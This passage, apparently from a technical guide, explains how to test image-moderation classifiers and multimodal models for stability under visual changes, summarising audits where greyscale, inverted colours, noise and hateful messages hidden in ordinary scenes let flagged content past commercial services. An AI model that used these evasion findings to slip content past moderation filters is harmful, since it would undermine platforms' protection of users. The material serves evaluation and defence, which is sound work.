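a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to the survey statistician Kish. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7, so the 4,000 verdicts carry as much information as 4,000/6.7, or about 597, independent ones. The 95% margin of error is

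1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the flip rate and N the number of independent verdicts. With p = 0.06, the margin is 0.7 percentage points for N = 4,000 but 1.9 points for N = 597. If 12 items flip every time, ρ is 1, N is only 200, and the margin is 3.3 points.

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on a mathematics test with the same questions in ten languages, much as a moderation test includes the same content in many renderings. The standard error was 0.86 points when Miller treated all the answers as independent and 1.62 points after grouping them by question, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between answers to the same question. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, grouping the answers by passage tripled the standard error.

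Adding more renderings of the same items provides little extra information. Going from 20 to 40 renderings of each of the 200 items doubles the number of verdicts to 8,000, but the equivalent number of independent verdicts rises only from 597 to 630. That number can't exceed 200/0.3, or about 667, however many renderings the tester adds. Testing 400 items with 20 renderings each also takes 8,000 verdicts, but these are equivalent to 1,194 independent ones. Extra renderings are still useful for finding rare faults.

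The tester doesn't have to know ρ. Miller's method is to average the results for each question, then calculate the standard error from those averages. In the example, the tester would work out the share of renderings that flipped for each of the 200 items, then divide the standard deviation of those shares by √200.

Resampling by item, also called a clustered bootstrap, gives an interval for more complicated measures too:

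1. Draw 200 items at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and keep all 20 verdicts for each item drawn.
2. Calculate the flip rate in this new set.
3. Repeat several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If 12 items caused all the flips, most draws would include between 6 and 19 of them, so the interval would run from 3% to 9.5%. Resampling the 4,000 verdicts one by one would give an interval of about 5.3% to 6.7%, which is far too narrow. If several seed items come from the same meme template, the tester should draw whole templates instead of individual items.

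These methods need enough items. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that account for grouping. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formulas below a few hundred data points. For grouped questions, it uses a Bayesian model that estimates a separate success rate for each group. When no verdict flips, the usual formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero. If none of 200 items changes verdict in any rendering, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of such items would.

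To compare two classifiers, the tester should give both the same renderings and analyse the difference item by item, as Miller recommends. Suppose their flip rates are 6% and 8%, with ρ at 0.3 for both. The margin on the difference is 2.9 points if the results are treated as separate samples, but 2.1 points if they are paired and the classifiers' flip shares have a correlation of 0.5 across items. Some correlation is likely, since 31 of the 41 pictures that changed GPT-5.5's answer in Jung and colleagues' test also changed a small open model's answer.

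### Testing many transformations at once

When a tester compares 20 transformations, one can look worse than the rest by chance, even if all 20 have the same true flip rate. If that rate is 6%, each transformation flips about 12 of the 200 items on average. If the flips are also independent, there is nearly an even chance that at least one transformation will flip 19 or more items (9.5%). Testing each transformation at the usual 5% significance level gives a 64% chance of at least one false finding.

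Holm's method limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. For each transformation, the tester calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the transformation makes no difference. With 20 transformations, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits a first search for faults. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either correction to all the comparisons the tester runs, including any the tester might prefer to leave out.

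A transformation can change verdicts and still fail a correction for multiple comparisons. None of the 180 comparisons of different presentations in Zhang and colleagues' study passed Holm's correction, which required the smallest p-value to be below 0.0003. With 18 items, the number in one of their main tests, a comparison can pass only if at least 13 items change verdict, all in the same direction. A tester who cares about a few transformations should name them before testing and correct only for those.

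### The noise floor

Some systems give different verdicts on the same file. The share of verdicts that change when the tester resubmits an identical image is the noise floor, and it varies widely between systems:

- *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) describes repeated runs on 43 video clips. In eight setups that used Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 16% and 37% of the clips changed label at least once.
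- In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a medical model judged 60 items twice, and three of the verdicts differed. With a blank image in place of the real one, five differed.
- Chen and colleagues ran each of their 150 requests ten times, and at most 2.7% ever changed result.

The tester has to measure the floor on the system under test, with the settings the operator uses. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, may reduce the noise. Miller advises against lowering it just for that purpose, because this can also change the model's behaviour.

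Suppose the tester submits each of the 200 seed images 20 more times, unaltered, and the classifier allows 80 of the 4,000 copies. The noise floor is 2%, so changes of appearance account for about 4 of the 6 percentage points. The worst-case rate needs a separate floor because, if those 80 verdict changes were independent, about a third of the images would get a different verdict at least once without any alteration.

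The floor and the flip rate must also use the same unit. Chen and colleagues report that rewording a request moved results 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning it. But they compare the spread of single answers across wordings with the spread of 150-answer averages across reruns, and averages vary much less than single answers. If we instead count the answers that differ between two runs, their data imply that rewording changed roughly 20 times as many answers as rerunning for one model, three times as many for another and about the same number for the third.

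Noise can also come from the service's hardware or an unannounced update. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), researchers resent 100 ranking requests unchanged to a shared service a day later, and only 78 rankings matched exactly. In another experiment, typical agreement was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days, so most of the disagreement was unrelated to the date. It is still safest to submit originals, repeats and renderings in random order over the same period.

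The tester can check particular verdict changes by resubmitting both versions. *JevOut* (2026) did this ten times for each of 100 cases in which added text had changed a model's answer. In 94 cases the change recurred and the model also answered the original correctly at least eight times in ten.

### Borderline items

Starting only from flagged items can create flips that have nothing to do with appearance. Suppose a collection of prohibited items includes 48 that the classifier flags half the time, whatever they look like. On first submission, the classifier flags about 24 of them, and these enter the test along with 176 items that it always flags. If each item has 20 renderings, the classifier then allows half the renderings of those 24 items, which produces 240 flips in 4,000 verdicts, a flip rate of 6%. The other 24 never enter the test, although the classifier would flag half of their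 renderings too. If the tester had included all 48, the flips in the two directions would have balanced.

Resubmitting the original images to the classifier exposes this problem only if its scores for the same file vary. An item could score 0.51 every time, yet almost any change to the image may push it below the 0.50 threshold. The tester can make a trivial change, such as a margin one pixel wider, and compare its flip rate with that of dark mode. If the two rates are equal, dark mode has no special effect, and the classifier has too many items near its threshold.

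Testers should ideally draw prohibited items at random, whatever the classifier's first verdict on them, and report flips in both directions. If the test has to start from flagged items, the tester should submit each item once to select it and again to set the baseline. Breaking the flip rate down by starting score also helps, though confidence doesn't always predict which items will flip. Jung and colleagues found that the chance of a flip barely depended on the model's confidence on the original picture.

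Selection can also distort results on harmless images. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) criticises an experiment whose designers kept only harmless images that the safety filter under test had already passed, and rewrote any prompt that set off a false alarm. This selection guaranteed a false positive rate near zero on unaltered images, and the measured rate was at most 0.4%.

### Stable but useless classifiers

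A classifier that flags everything has a flip rate and a worst-case flip rate of zero, and no noise. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) proves more generally that no measure of agreement within a single case can distinguish a system that always gives the right answer from one that always gives the same answer. The test needs at least two cases with different right answers to tell these systems apart.

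Real models can come close to this extreme. Zhang and colleagues showed multimodal models pictures of an agent moving through a simple grid world and asked whether it had completed its task. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts whether the pictures arrived as one combined image or separately, for an agreement score of 1.000, but it recognised only one of 18 successful runs in either format. In the combined format, Qwen3-32B accepted every successful run and every failed run paired with them.

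Harmless controls expose such classifiers. But if the controls did not go through the same transformations as the prohibited items, a classifier could score well just by detecting the transformation. In experiments with SelfGuard, for example, Jing and colleagues took pictures of harmful written requests, varied the font, size and colour, and covered parts of the text. They first mixed these with ordinary photographs and questions, then with harmless requests that they had turned into pictures and altered in the same way. The table gives the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

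| Detector | Against ordinary photographs | Against harmless text with the same changes |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect-7B | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| HiddenDetect-13B | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| JailDAM | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| SelfGuard | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Two of the three rival detectors fell to nearly chance level, and HiddenDetect-7B usually scored the harmless text higher than the harmful text. From the first column alone, all four detectors would have seemed able to recognise harmful writing.

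Either the typography or the wording could explain the fall, because the harmless requests came from XSTest, a collection written to sound dangerous. In a separate test on harmless questions with alarming words, the same three rival detectors raised false alarms on 45% to 82% of items, against 18% for SelfGuard. A third set of plainly innocent sentences, rendered in the same way, would separate the two causes.

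Pairing each prohibited item with a similar harmless one also lets the tester score the two together. Under the imaginary policy against picnics, the tester renders "The picnic starts at noon" and "The meeting starts at noon" in the same way, and counts the pair as correct only if the classifier flags the first and allows the second. A classifier that flags everything or allows everything therefore scores zero.

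### What a report must state

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a flip rate or repeat the test. The example entries are invented and build on the 200 flagged items.

| What to state | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System, settings and dates | Model version, image detail setting, policy text and threshold; all submissions in random order over three days |
| Choice of seed items | 215 prohibited items drawn at random; the classifier flagged 200 and allowed 15 |
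| Renderings and expected verdicts | 20 per item, all "must stay"; full list attached |
| Legibility rule and exclusions | Four of five readers correct; 31 renderings replaced; no failed requests |
| Flips from flagged to allowed | 240 of 4,000 (6.0%; 95% interval 4.1% to 7.9%, resampled by item) |
| Flips from allowed to flagged | 24 of 300 (8.0%), from only 15 items |
| Worst case | 59 of 200 flagged items (30%) flipped at least once in 20 renderings |
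| Noise floor | 80 of 4,000 identical copies (2.0%); 22 of 200 items (11%) changed at least once in 20 submissions |
| Harmless controls | 200 matched items, 196 allowed in plain form; the classifier flagged 98 of their 3,920 renderings (2.5%) |
| Scores, if available | Average size and direction of the change; flip rate by starting score |
| Comparisons made | All 20 transformations tested; Holm's correction applied to all 20 |

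The report should also include a file with one row per submission, listing the item number, rendering, score and verdict. Readers can use this file to recalculate the flip rates and resample the items, and it needn't contain any prohibited content.

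## What ordinary image changes do to current moderation services

In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues published an audit of three commercial moderation services: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google's SafeSearch. They sent about 600,000 queries and tested seven simple image changes, such as blurring or removing colour, without tailoring them to any service. Every service allowed altered versions of some pornographic pictures that it had flagged in their original form. For the three simplest changes, flip rates ranged from under 1% to 44%.

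### Pornography on three services

The researchers compared the three services on pornography because all three check for it. They drew 1,000 images at random from LSPD, a research collection for testing pornography detectors, and submitted them unaltered. Google flagged 985, Amazon 962 and OpenAI 912. The researchers then altered the images each service had flagged and counted how many that service now allowed.

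Three of the changes have a fixed effect: converting to greyscale, inverting the colours to make a negative, and swapping the red, green and blue channels. Swapping the channels tints skin unnaturally but leaves every shape in place. The table gives the share of flagged images that each service allowed after each change, and the number of images that this share implies.

| Change | Amazon (962 flagged) | Google (985 flagged) | OpenAI (912 flagged) |
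|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% (17) | 1.12% (11) | 4.17% (38) |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.12% (30) | 0.81% (8) | 1.32% (12) |
| Colours inverted | 43.97% (423) | 6.29% (62) | 8.11% (74) |

Amazon's result for inverted colours is very different from the rest. For 423 pictures, the negative received no moderation label of any severity. Amazon doesn't disclose enough about its model for outsiders to say why.

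Some of the other gaps between services may be due to chance. OpenAI's rate for inverted colours is 1.8 points above Google's, but with samples of this size, chance could produce a gap of up to about 2.3 points. OpenAI's greyscale rate is higher than the other two by more than chance would explain. The ranking of the services depends on the change, as it did in the 2023 OASIS tests. Amazon did worst on inverted colours but better than OpenAI on greyscale. An operator choosing between the services should weight each change by how often its users make it, and few people post images with inverted colours.

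The greyscale figures are probably the most useful in the audit. Greyscale is a standard photo filter, and people can plainly recognise a naked body in a black-and-white photograph, so the changed verdicts are hard to attribute to illegible images.

The audit doesn't report a worst-case flip rate across the three changes, but its counts give a range. The number of images that flipped at least once is between the largest count in a column and the column's total, so the worst-case rate is 6% to 8% for Google, 8% to 14% for OpenAI, and 44% to 49% for Amazon.

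### Violence, self-harm and memes

The researchers tested OpenAI's service, which is free, on two more collections. It flagged 704 of 3,010 images (23.4%) in a subset of *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) limited to sexual content, violence and self-harm. It also flagged 1,337 of 11,605 memes (11.5%) in the Hateful Memes collection.

| Change | Pornography (912 flagged) | UnsafeBench subset (704 flagged) | Hateful Memes (1,337 flagged) |
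|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Colour channels swapped | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |
| Colours inverted | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |

Removing the colour flipped the verdict on about one in six flagged images in the UnsafeBench subset, roughly four times the rate for the pornography sample. Within the subset, verdicts on self-harm images flipped most often on average across the changes, followed by those on sexual images, while verdicts on violent images generally flipped least.

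Differences in starting scores could explain much of why OpenAI's service appears to depend more on colour when it judges self-harm than when it judges pornography. The service flagged 91% of the pornography sample but only 23% of the UnsafeBench subset, so many of the 704 images may have scored just above the threshold. The audit reports only yes-or-no verdicts, but omni-moderation also returns scores, so anyone who repeats the audit could check this by comparing images from the different collections that started with similar scores.

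Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. When Qu and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, it reached an F1 score of 0.85 on sexual images but only 0.59 on self-harm images, so self-harm may be harder to detect. Violence doesn't fit the pattern, because violent images flipped least in the audit even though GPT-4V scored lower on them (0.74) than on sexual images.

Some of the flips may also have corrected wrong verdicts. UnsafeBench's annotators judged 6,098 of its 10,146 images safe. Alecci and colleagues chose images by category and used the service's own first verdict as the baseline, because the labels contain mistakes and don't always match a service's policy. This is a sensible way to measure stability, but the 3,010 images probably include harmless ones. If OpenAI wrongly flagged a harmless picture in colour and allowed it in greyscale, Alecci and colleagues counted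 the change as a successful attack.

OpenAI's service does not check images for hate, so it flagged memes only for sexual content, violence or self-harm. Inverting the colours changed the verdict on 287 of the 1,337 flagged memes, but none of those verdicts concerned hate. The researchers conclude that simple changes affect hateful memes whose meaning depends on picture and text together. Their figures can't show this, because the service may have flagged a meme for a gun in the photograph without taking the caption into account. The researchers removed the categories that the service does not check from UnsafeBench, but they kept all the memes.

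### Blur and noise

The other four changes were two kinds of blur and two kinds of random noise, which a tester can apply at any strength. Sending each original and each fixed change once would take at most about 70,000 queries, so the great majority of the 600,000 queries used the same few thousand pictures at different strengths of blur or noise. The large total is therefore a poor measure of how precise the results are.

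Random noise of unlimited strength had a 100% flip rate, and black and white specks scattered over the picture eventually flipped all but 4 of the 912 pornographic images at OpenAI. Neither result proves much. The results for the two blurs are harder to interpret. Under one blur, 99 images stayed flagged at every strength tested, and under the other, 128 did. Perhaps people could still recognise those pictures, or perhaps the service flags any blurred, skin-coloured shape. Blurring ordinary beach photographs and portraits the same way would have shown which explanation was right.

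For a fairer comparison, the researchers set a minimum for MS-SSIM, the similarity score described earlier, and for each image used the strongest version that still met it. With the minimum at 0.6, the black and white specks flipped the verdict on 45.53% of flagged images at Amazon, 31.68% at Google and 30.37% at OpenAI. The researchers take this as evidence that a verdict can flip without the picture being destroyed. That is probably true of many of the images, but they didn't ask anyone what was visible in them.

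The method can also miss flips, because an image counts as stable if its verdict changes under light noise and changes back under the strongest noise that meets the minimum. The 30% for OpenAI could therefore be too high, because some images were no longer recognisable, or too low, because some flipped only at a lower strength. The researchers did not apply the minimum to the three fixed changes. This matters little for greyscale, but it means the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

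### What the audit did not count

The researchers counted only flips from flagged to allowed. OpenAI's service initially allowed 10,268 of the memes, and the audit does not report how it judged altered versions of them. If inverting the colours had made the service flag 2.8% of those memes, it would have added 287 flags, the same number it removed, so the total would have stayed the same even though the set of flagged memes changed. Starting only from flagged images also favours borderline items, which raises the flip rate for reasons unrelated to appearance. Since the audit reports no repeat submissions of unaltered images, some of the smallest counts, such as Google's 8 flips for swapped channels, could be due entirely to the service giving inconsistent verdicts on identical images.

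Without harmless images as controls, we can't tell whether a low rate is good. Google had the lowest rate on all three fixed changes and also flagged the most originals. It may recognise pornography well in any colour, or it may flag images readily in general. Testing a few hundred altered holiday photographs would have distinguished between these explanations.

The seven changes also leave out cropping, resizing, recompression, added captions and screenshot frames, all of which are common when people share pictures. Results for photographic negatives are a poor guide to how the services would handle dark mode. The audit supports the researchers' main conclusion that operators should not rely on one of these services as their only barrier, but operators can't use it to estimate how many ordinary reposts would get a different verdict from the original.

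The OpenAI results may also become outdated quickly. The researchers used "omni-moderation-latest", a name OpenAI keeps when it replaces the model behind it.

### Stable under one kind of noise, helpless under another

Qu and colleagues had earlier found that random noise had almost no effect. They tested five conventional image classifiers and two multimodal models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, all publicly downloadable. For each model, they repeatedly drew 500 images it had classified correctly, added noise too faint for people to notice, and measured how often the model was still right. The draws could include safe as well as unsafe images, so false alarms counted as errors, unlike in the 2026 audit.

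The five conventional classifiers stayed right on at least 99.9% of the images. On photographs, InstructBLIP stayed right on 99.5% and LLaVA on 94.5%. LLaVA's lower figure may have little to do with the noise, since LLaVA answers in sentences that a second model has to sort into "safe" and "unsafe".

Random noise thus flipped practically no verdicts in one study and all of them in the other because the noise differed in strength. Qu and colleagues stopped at noise that nobody would see, while Alecci and colleagues continued until the picture was lost. A moderation team needs to know what happens in between, where the noise is obvious but people can still recognise the picture, and only the results with a minimum similarity cover that range.

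Qu and colleagues also tried noise of the same maximum size, but used the classifier's internal calculations to choose how to change each pixel to make a wrong answer more likely. One standard method left the conventional classifiers right on at most 0.3% of the images. With the same method, LLaVA was still right on 71% of photographs and InstructBLIP on 47%, though another method reduced these figures to 46% and 16%. The calculation requires access to the model, so the researchers left out GPT-4V, and outsiders could not run it directly on a commercial service. Still, a classifier that gets a perfect score on a vendor's random-noise test may fail completely on noise chosen to mislead it.

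Most of the classifiers were also more vulnerable to this calculated noise on AI-generated images than on photographs. The researchers examined four of the conventional classifiers and found that they tended to be less confident about the generated images even without the noise. Low initial confidence may also explain OpenAI's higher flip rates on UnsafeBench.

A smaller experiment in the same paper used changes closer to those people make to pictures. The researchers took 40 photographs that conventional classifiers had correctly flagged as sexual or violent. They used an image generator to repaint each one as an oil painting at six strengths, and also made versions laid out as grids of smaller pictures. They then checked by eye whether the content was still there, which left only 17 photographs and 153 altered versions in the test. The three classifiers tested generally got fewer right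 as the painting style grew stronger and the grids finer.

Seventeen photographs are too few for a reliable rate, but the discarded ones show why the check was needed. Without it, the researchers would have blamed the classifiers for missing content that was no longer there. They also concede that whether a painting of something unsafe is itself unsafe remains unsettled. Under a rule like Meta's exemption for cartoons, some of the changed verdicts might be correct.

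### What developers report about their own models

Xu and colleagues, who developed the multimodal moderation model SafeVision, give the clearest report of stability. They tested how often it assigned 2,454 images from their own collection, VisionHarm-T, to the correct one of ten categories. Its accuracy was 92.0% on the originals, 91.6% with added noise, 90.6% under a red filter and 90.3% at a slightly lower resolution.

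These drops are small. The test improves on the 2026 audit by including 849 safe images, so it also measures false alarms. But accuracy shows only the net change. A fall of 1.7 points means about 42 fewer correct answers, and more than 42 verdicts may have changed.

The images were also unusually clear-cut. The developers kept a harmful image only if four multimodal models all agreed that it belonged in its category, which removes many of the borderline cases that flip most easily. Overall accuracy can also hide failures in small categories. Of the 2,454 images, 1,155 show weapons or drugs, alcohol or tobacco, and only 15 show self-harm. If the red filter had made SafeVision misjudge every self-harm image, overall accuracy would have fallen by at most 0.6 points. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about self-harm, the category that flipped most often at OpenAI.

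Qu and colleagues found something similar with PerspectiveVision, their own moderation model, which they made by training LLaVA on UnsafeBench. Its verdicts stayed correct on 98.6% of test images with faint random noise, and on an average of 95.2% across random noise and three kinds of calculated noise. LLaVA without this training had averaged between 67% and 73%. On generated images from another collection, PerspectiveVision averaged 91.2%. As with SafeVision, the model's developers produced these figures themselves, and neither team tested inverted colours.

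These tests do not cover two other well-known guard models. Alecci and colleagues leave ShieldGemma 2, an open model from Google, to future work because testers have to run it on their own hardware. Xu and colleagues included Meta's Llama Guard 3 in their comparison but gave altered images only to SafeVision. Llama Guard 3 chose the right category for 28% of the unaltered images, so its flip rate on VisionHarm-T would mean little, since most of the changed verdicts would have been wrong before the change.

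In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse with a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it works. The card has sections on performance in testing and in use, demographic differences and known limitations, but none devoted to altered images. According to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards.

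The card's demographic results show why an average over all images isn't enough. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier detected about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85% to 90% for the other racial groups. Changes in brightness or colour could widen that gap or leave it unchanged, and an overall flip rate would not show which. Outside researchers can't easily test this themselves, as they can with pornography or memes, because possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier on restricted data through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation. A test on altered images would need a similar arrangement, so the results will probably become public only if the developer or a partner with legal access publishes them.

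## Testing against renderings chosen to hide the content

Suppose a classifier enforces the imaginary policy against picnics and misses one legible rendering in 1,000. It will almost certainly catch someone who posts an ordinary announcement. But someone trying to evade it needs to find only one rendering it misses, and can then post that picture from a hundred accounts or set next week's announcement in the same style. The worst-case flip rate reflects that person's chances of success better than the average does, but it covers only the renderings the tester thought of.

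An adversary still has to make a picture that the intended audience can understand, but may give that audience a hint. For example, a caption telling viewers to step back from the screen may let them read a message that nobody would notice in an ordinary reading test. The tester can run the reading test with and without such a hint and report flip rates for both.

### What the adversary can find out

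NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats*, "white-box" attackers know the whole system, "gray-box" attackers know part of it, such as its general design, and "black-box" attackers have the same access as any member of the public. For a moderation test, it helps to divide black-box attackers by what the system reveals to them.

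| Adversary's access | What the adversary can do | How a tester can imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Guess, or reuse pictures that got past another system | Prepare all the renderings before seeing any verdict and submit each once |
| Verdicts only | Keep trying until the classifier allows a rendering | Fix the number of attempts and report success after, say, 1, 10 and 100 |
| Scores | Tell which changes bring an item closer to the threshold, even if the verdict stays the same | Let the scores guide the search, with the same limits on attempts |
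| Full model | Calculate which changes will mislead the classifier | Have the developer run the search, or use a downloadable model |

The right assumption about an adversary's access depends on the product. OpenAI's omni-moderation returns scores to developers, so a platform that relies on it alone should assume that an adversary can get them too. On a platform with a private classifier, a poster may learn only whether a post stayed up, and may lose an account with each attempt. A report on such a search should state the adversary's goal, the adversary's access, and the number of attempts, in addition to what any test report must contain.

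### What an unsuccessful search shows

The classifier has a weakness if a search finds a legible rendering that it allows and the verdict holds when the tester resubmits the rendering. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a weakness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains why for small pixel changes. A model's true robustness is the share of test images for which no permitted change produces a wrong answer. Researchers estimate it by running attack programs, and the estimate is an upper bound because someone may later find a stronger attack.

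Random testing can miss rare renderings that flip the verdict. If a tester draws 1,000 renderings at random and none flips it, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all possible renderings would. But if there are a million possible renderings, as many as 3,000 could still flip the verdict. An adversary will be looking for these renderings, which ordinary users will rarely produce by accident.

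The tester can check the search by planting a fault. For example, they could alter a copy of the classifier so that it allows every picnic announcement in green type, then run the search on that copy. If the search doesn't find the green type within its allotted attempts, a search that finds nothing in the real classifier is weak evidence that it has no similar faults.

### Changes too small to see

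Much of the research on adversarial attacks concerns pixel changes that people can't see. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers proposed defences and others found attacks that got round them. Some researchers developed mathematical guarantees instead, but these cover only small changes. The work proposes training models to cope with visible, natural variation, such as different lighting or weather.

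The problem remains unsolved. In the UnsafeBench study, for example, the conventional classifiers failed almost completely on images with noise calculated to mislead them. The developer is in the best position to test for such attacks because it has full access to the model.

A different kind of image needs no invisible change. People can see the message in it, but the model reports only the surrounding scene.

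### Hateful messages in ordinary scenes

One well-known AI-generated picture shows well-dressed people on a city street at night. From a distance, their clothing spells "OBEY". Large light and dark areas form the letters, and the fine detail forms the faces and buildings.

In *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025), Qu, Yang and colleagues, including researchers who built UnsafeBench, tested whether moderation systems detect hateful messages in pictures like this. They combined 62 messages (23 slurs or hateful phrases and 39 pictures of symbols) with 30 harmless scenes to make 1,860 images. Three annotators looked for the message in each image, and if they saw nothing, they checked blurred and shrunken copies. By majority vote, they saw the message in the originals of 1,031 images and only in the altered copies of another 540. The researchers discarded the remaining 289 and tested six moderation classifiers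 and nine multimodal models on the other 1,571.

They also tested every system on the same messages displayed openly. The table gives the share of images flagged by the six classifiers and two of the multimodal models. The figures for the two models are averages over three yes-or-no questions.

| System | Slurs, shown openly | Slurs, hidden | Symbols, shown openly | Symbols, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
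| Q16 (open-source) | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2% | 3.3% | 23.1% | 3.6% |
| Microsoft, multimodal service | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| Microsoft, image service | 0% | 0% | 12.8% | 0.9% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 3.2% |

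The columns for openly displayed messages matter as much as those for hidden ones because they show whether a classifier detects the content when it isn't hidden. Omni-moderation doesn't check images for hate and missed nearly all the messages in both forms, so its result reflects a gap in coverage rather than an effect of hiding. Microsoft's multimodal service flagged 17 of the 39 symbols in the open and almost none in the scenes, which is clearer evidence that hiding affects detection. GPT-4o's perfect score on open messages is expected because the researchers had used it to choose the messages and dropped any it didn't consider hateful. Gemini 2 had no such advantage, and its detection rate still fell from almost 90% on open messages to 3% or 4% on hidden ones.

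The models also missed messages that were easy for people to see. Among images whose message the annotators noticed at once, GPT-4o flagged 5.3% of those with slurs and 4.0% of those with symbols. The annotators belonged to the research team and were looking for messages from a known list, so people new to the images might have noticed fewer.

Changing the prompt helped little. The researchers told the models to ignore fine detail and look for a larger pattern step by step, and the best result was 10.2% on slurs, from LLaVA-Next. That model had flagged only 8.7% of the openly displayed slurs under the simpler prompts, so the new prompt may partly have made it answer "yes" more often whatever the picture showed. The researchers didn't report how often harmless pictures also got a "yes".

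A second experiment suggests that the models fail because they can't read the hidden messages, rather than because they misjudge them. The researchers hid single digits in 260 pictures and asked the models what the pictures showed. The best model identified 9.5% of the digits. The researchers also found that CLIP, an image encoder used in several of the tested systems, grouped pictures by scene regardless of the message they contained.

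Blurring hateful images and then adjusting their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. The test included no harmless images as controls.

### Squint text on a working platform

Qu and colleagues made their own images, so their study doesn't show whether people post such images. For *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,076 such images from a production moderation pipeline. Most are profile photos with web addresses, contact details or slogans hidden in them. The researchers call this *squint text* because people can read it by squinting or looking at a smaller copy.

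They asked people and models to transcribe the text and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the correct text. A single missing letter in "picnic" costs 17 points, and an answer that is more than half wrong scores zero. Six people scored 98.6. The four leading models scored between 8.3 and 24.4 on the original images:

- GPT-6 Astra: 8.3
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 18.2
- Claude Opus 5: 22.3
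- Qwen3-VL-235B: 24.4

The smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 26.5, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. Nearly all the images mix Chinese characters with Latin letters, which also affects the ranking. Qwen3.5-9B beat Claude Opus 5 on the Chinese characters, but the two did equally well on the Latin letters.

The gap between people and models is real, but the way the images were collected probably widens it. The collection can include only hidden text that somebody eventually noticed, which favours the human readers. It also started from cases where the platform's own model had detected no text, which puts similar models at a disadvantage.

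Some failures are easier for an operator to detect than others. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest score, but on 561 images it replied that it couldn't read the text or view the image, so an operator could send those images to a person. Claude Opus 5 gave an empty answer on 437 images and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 445, and an operator can't distinguish those answers from correct ones about pictures without text.

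### Why the models miss it

Peng and colleagues looked for the cause in Qwen3.5-9B, whose internal calculations can be inspected. They first made 500 pairs of artificial pictures that differed only in whether they contained a hidden string. A simple classifier given only the output of the model's image encoder could tell which picture had the string, scoring 0.96 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The encoder's output therefore reflects whether text is present, even though the model may answer that there is none. Identifying which character was present from the same output was much harder.

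The next test examined *spatial selection*, or whether it helps to use only the right parts of the picture. Using only the patches on a character's strokes gave a score of 0.774 for identifying the character. Because that selection reveals the character's shape as well as its position, the researchers added two controls. Moving the same-shaped selection elsewhere reduced the score to 0.649. Choosing the same number of patches at random within the text area gave 0.684. That was better than choosing them at random from the whole picture, so knowing where the text is helps, but following the strokes helps more.

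They also tested whether fine texture obscures the letters. Blurring the real images without changing the number of patches raised the transcription score from 26.4 to 39.3. With the image reduced to 64 patches, the score was 29.2 without extra blurring and 67.0 with it. Raising the contrast alone did not improve the score. Fine texture is therefore a major cause of the low scores. The number of patches may also contribute, but reducing it removes some texture too, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

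Other studies support this. İncidelen and colleagues tested models on the two-layer images described in the discussion of reading tests. Once shrinking had removed the sharp letters, the models read the soft text in 94% to 100% of images. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) analyses 2,753 mistakes that disappeared when a model got a closer view of part of an image. The improvement came more often from a better rendering of detail the model already had than from extra pixels.

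Shrinking every upload might be enough to expose hidden content, but the evidence calls for caution. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 112 pictures that contained hidden words or objects. The models identified at most 5.4% of either kind when asked directly, but at least 91% after the pictures were shrunk. When a model failed a question, the procedure followed up with a hint that contained the correct answer, so some successes may have been agreement with the hint. Many of the pictures may also be illegible to people. In Peng and colleagues' study, two readers recovered the text in an average of only 35.7% of the 56 text images, even though they were allowed to squint.

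Shrinking the production images helped some models and hurt others. When tiny copies replaced the originals, Qwen3-VL-235B's score rose from 24 to 67 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 18 to 45, but Claude Opus 5's fell from 22 to 11 and GPT-6 Astra's from 8 to 6.

### Training a model to read squint text

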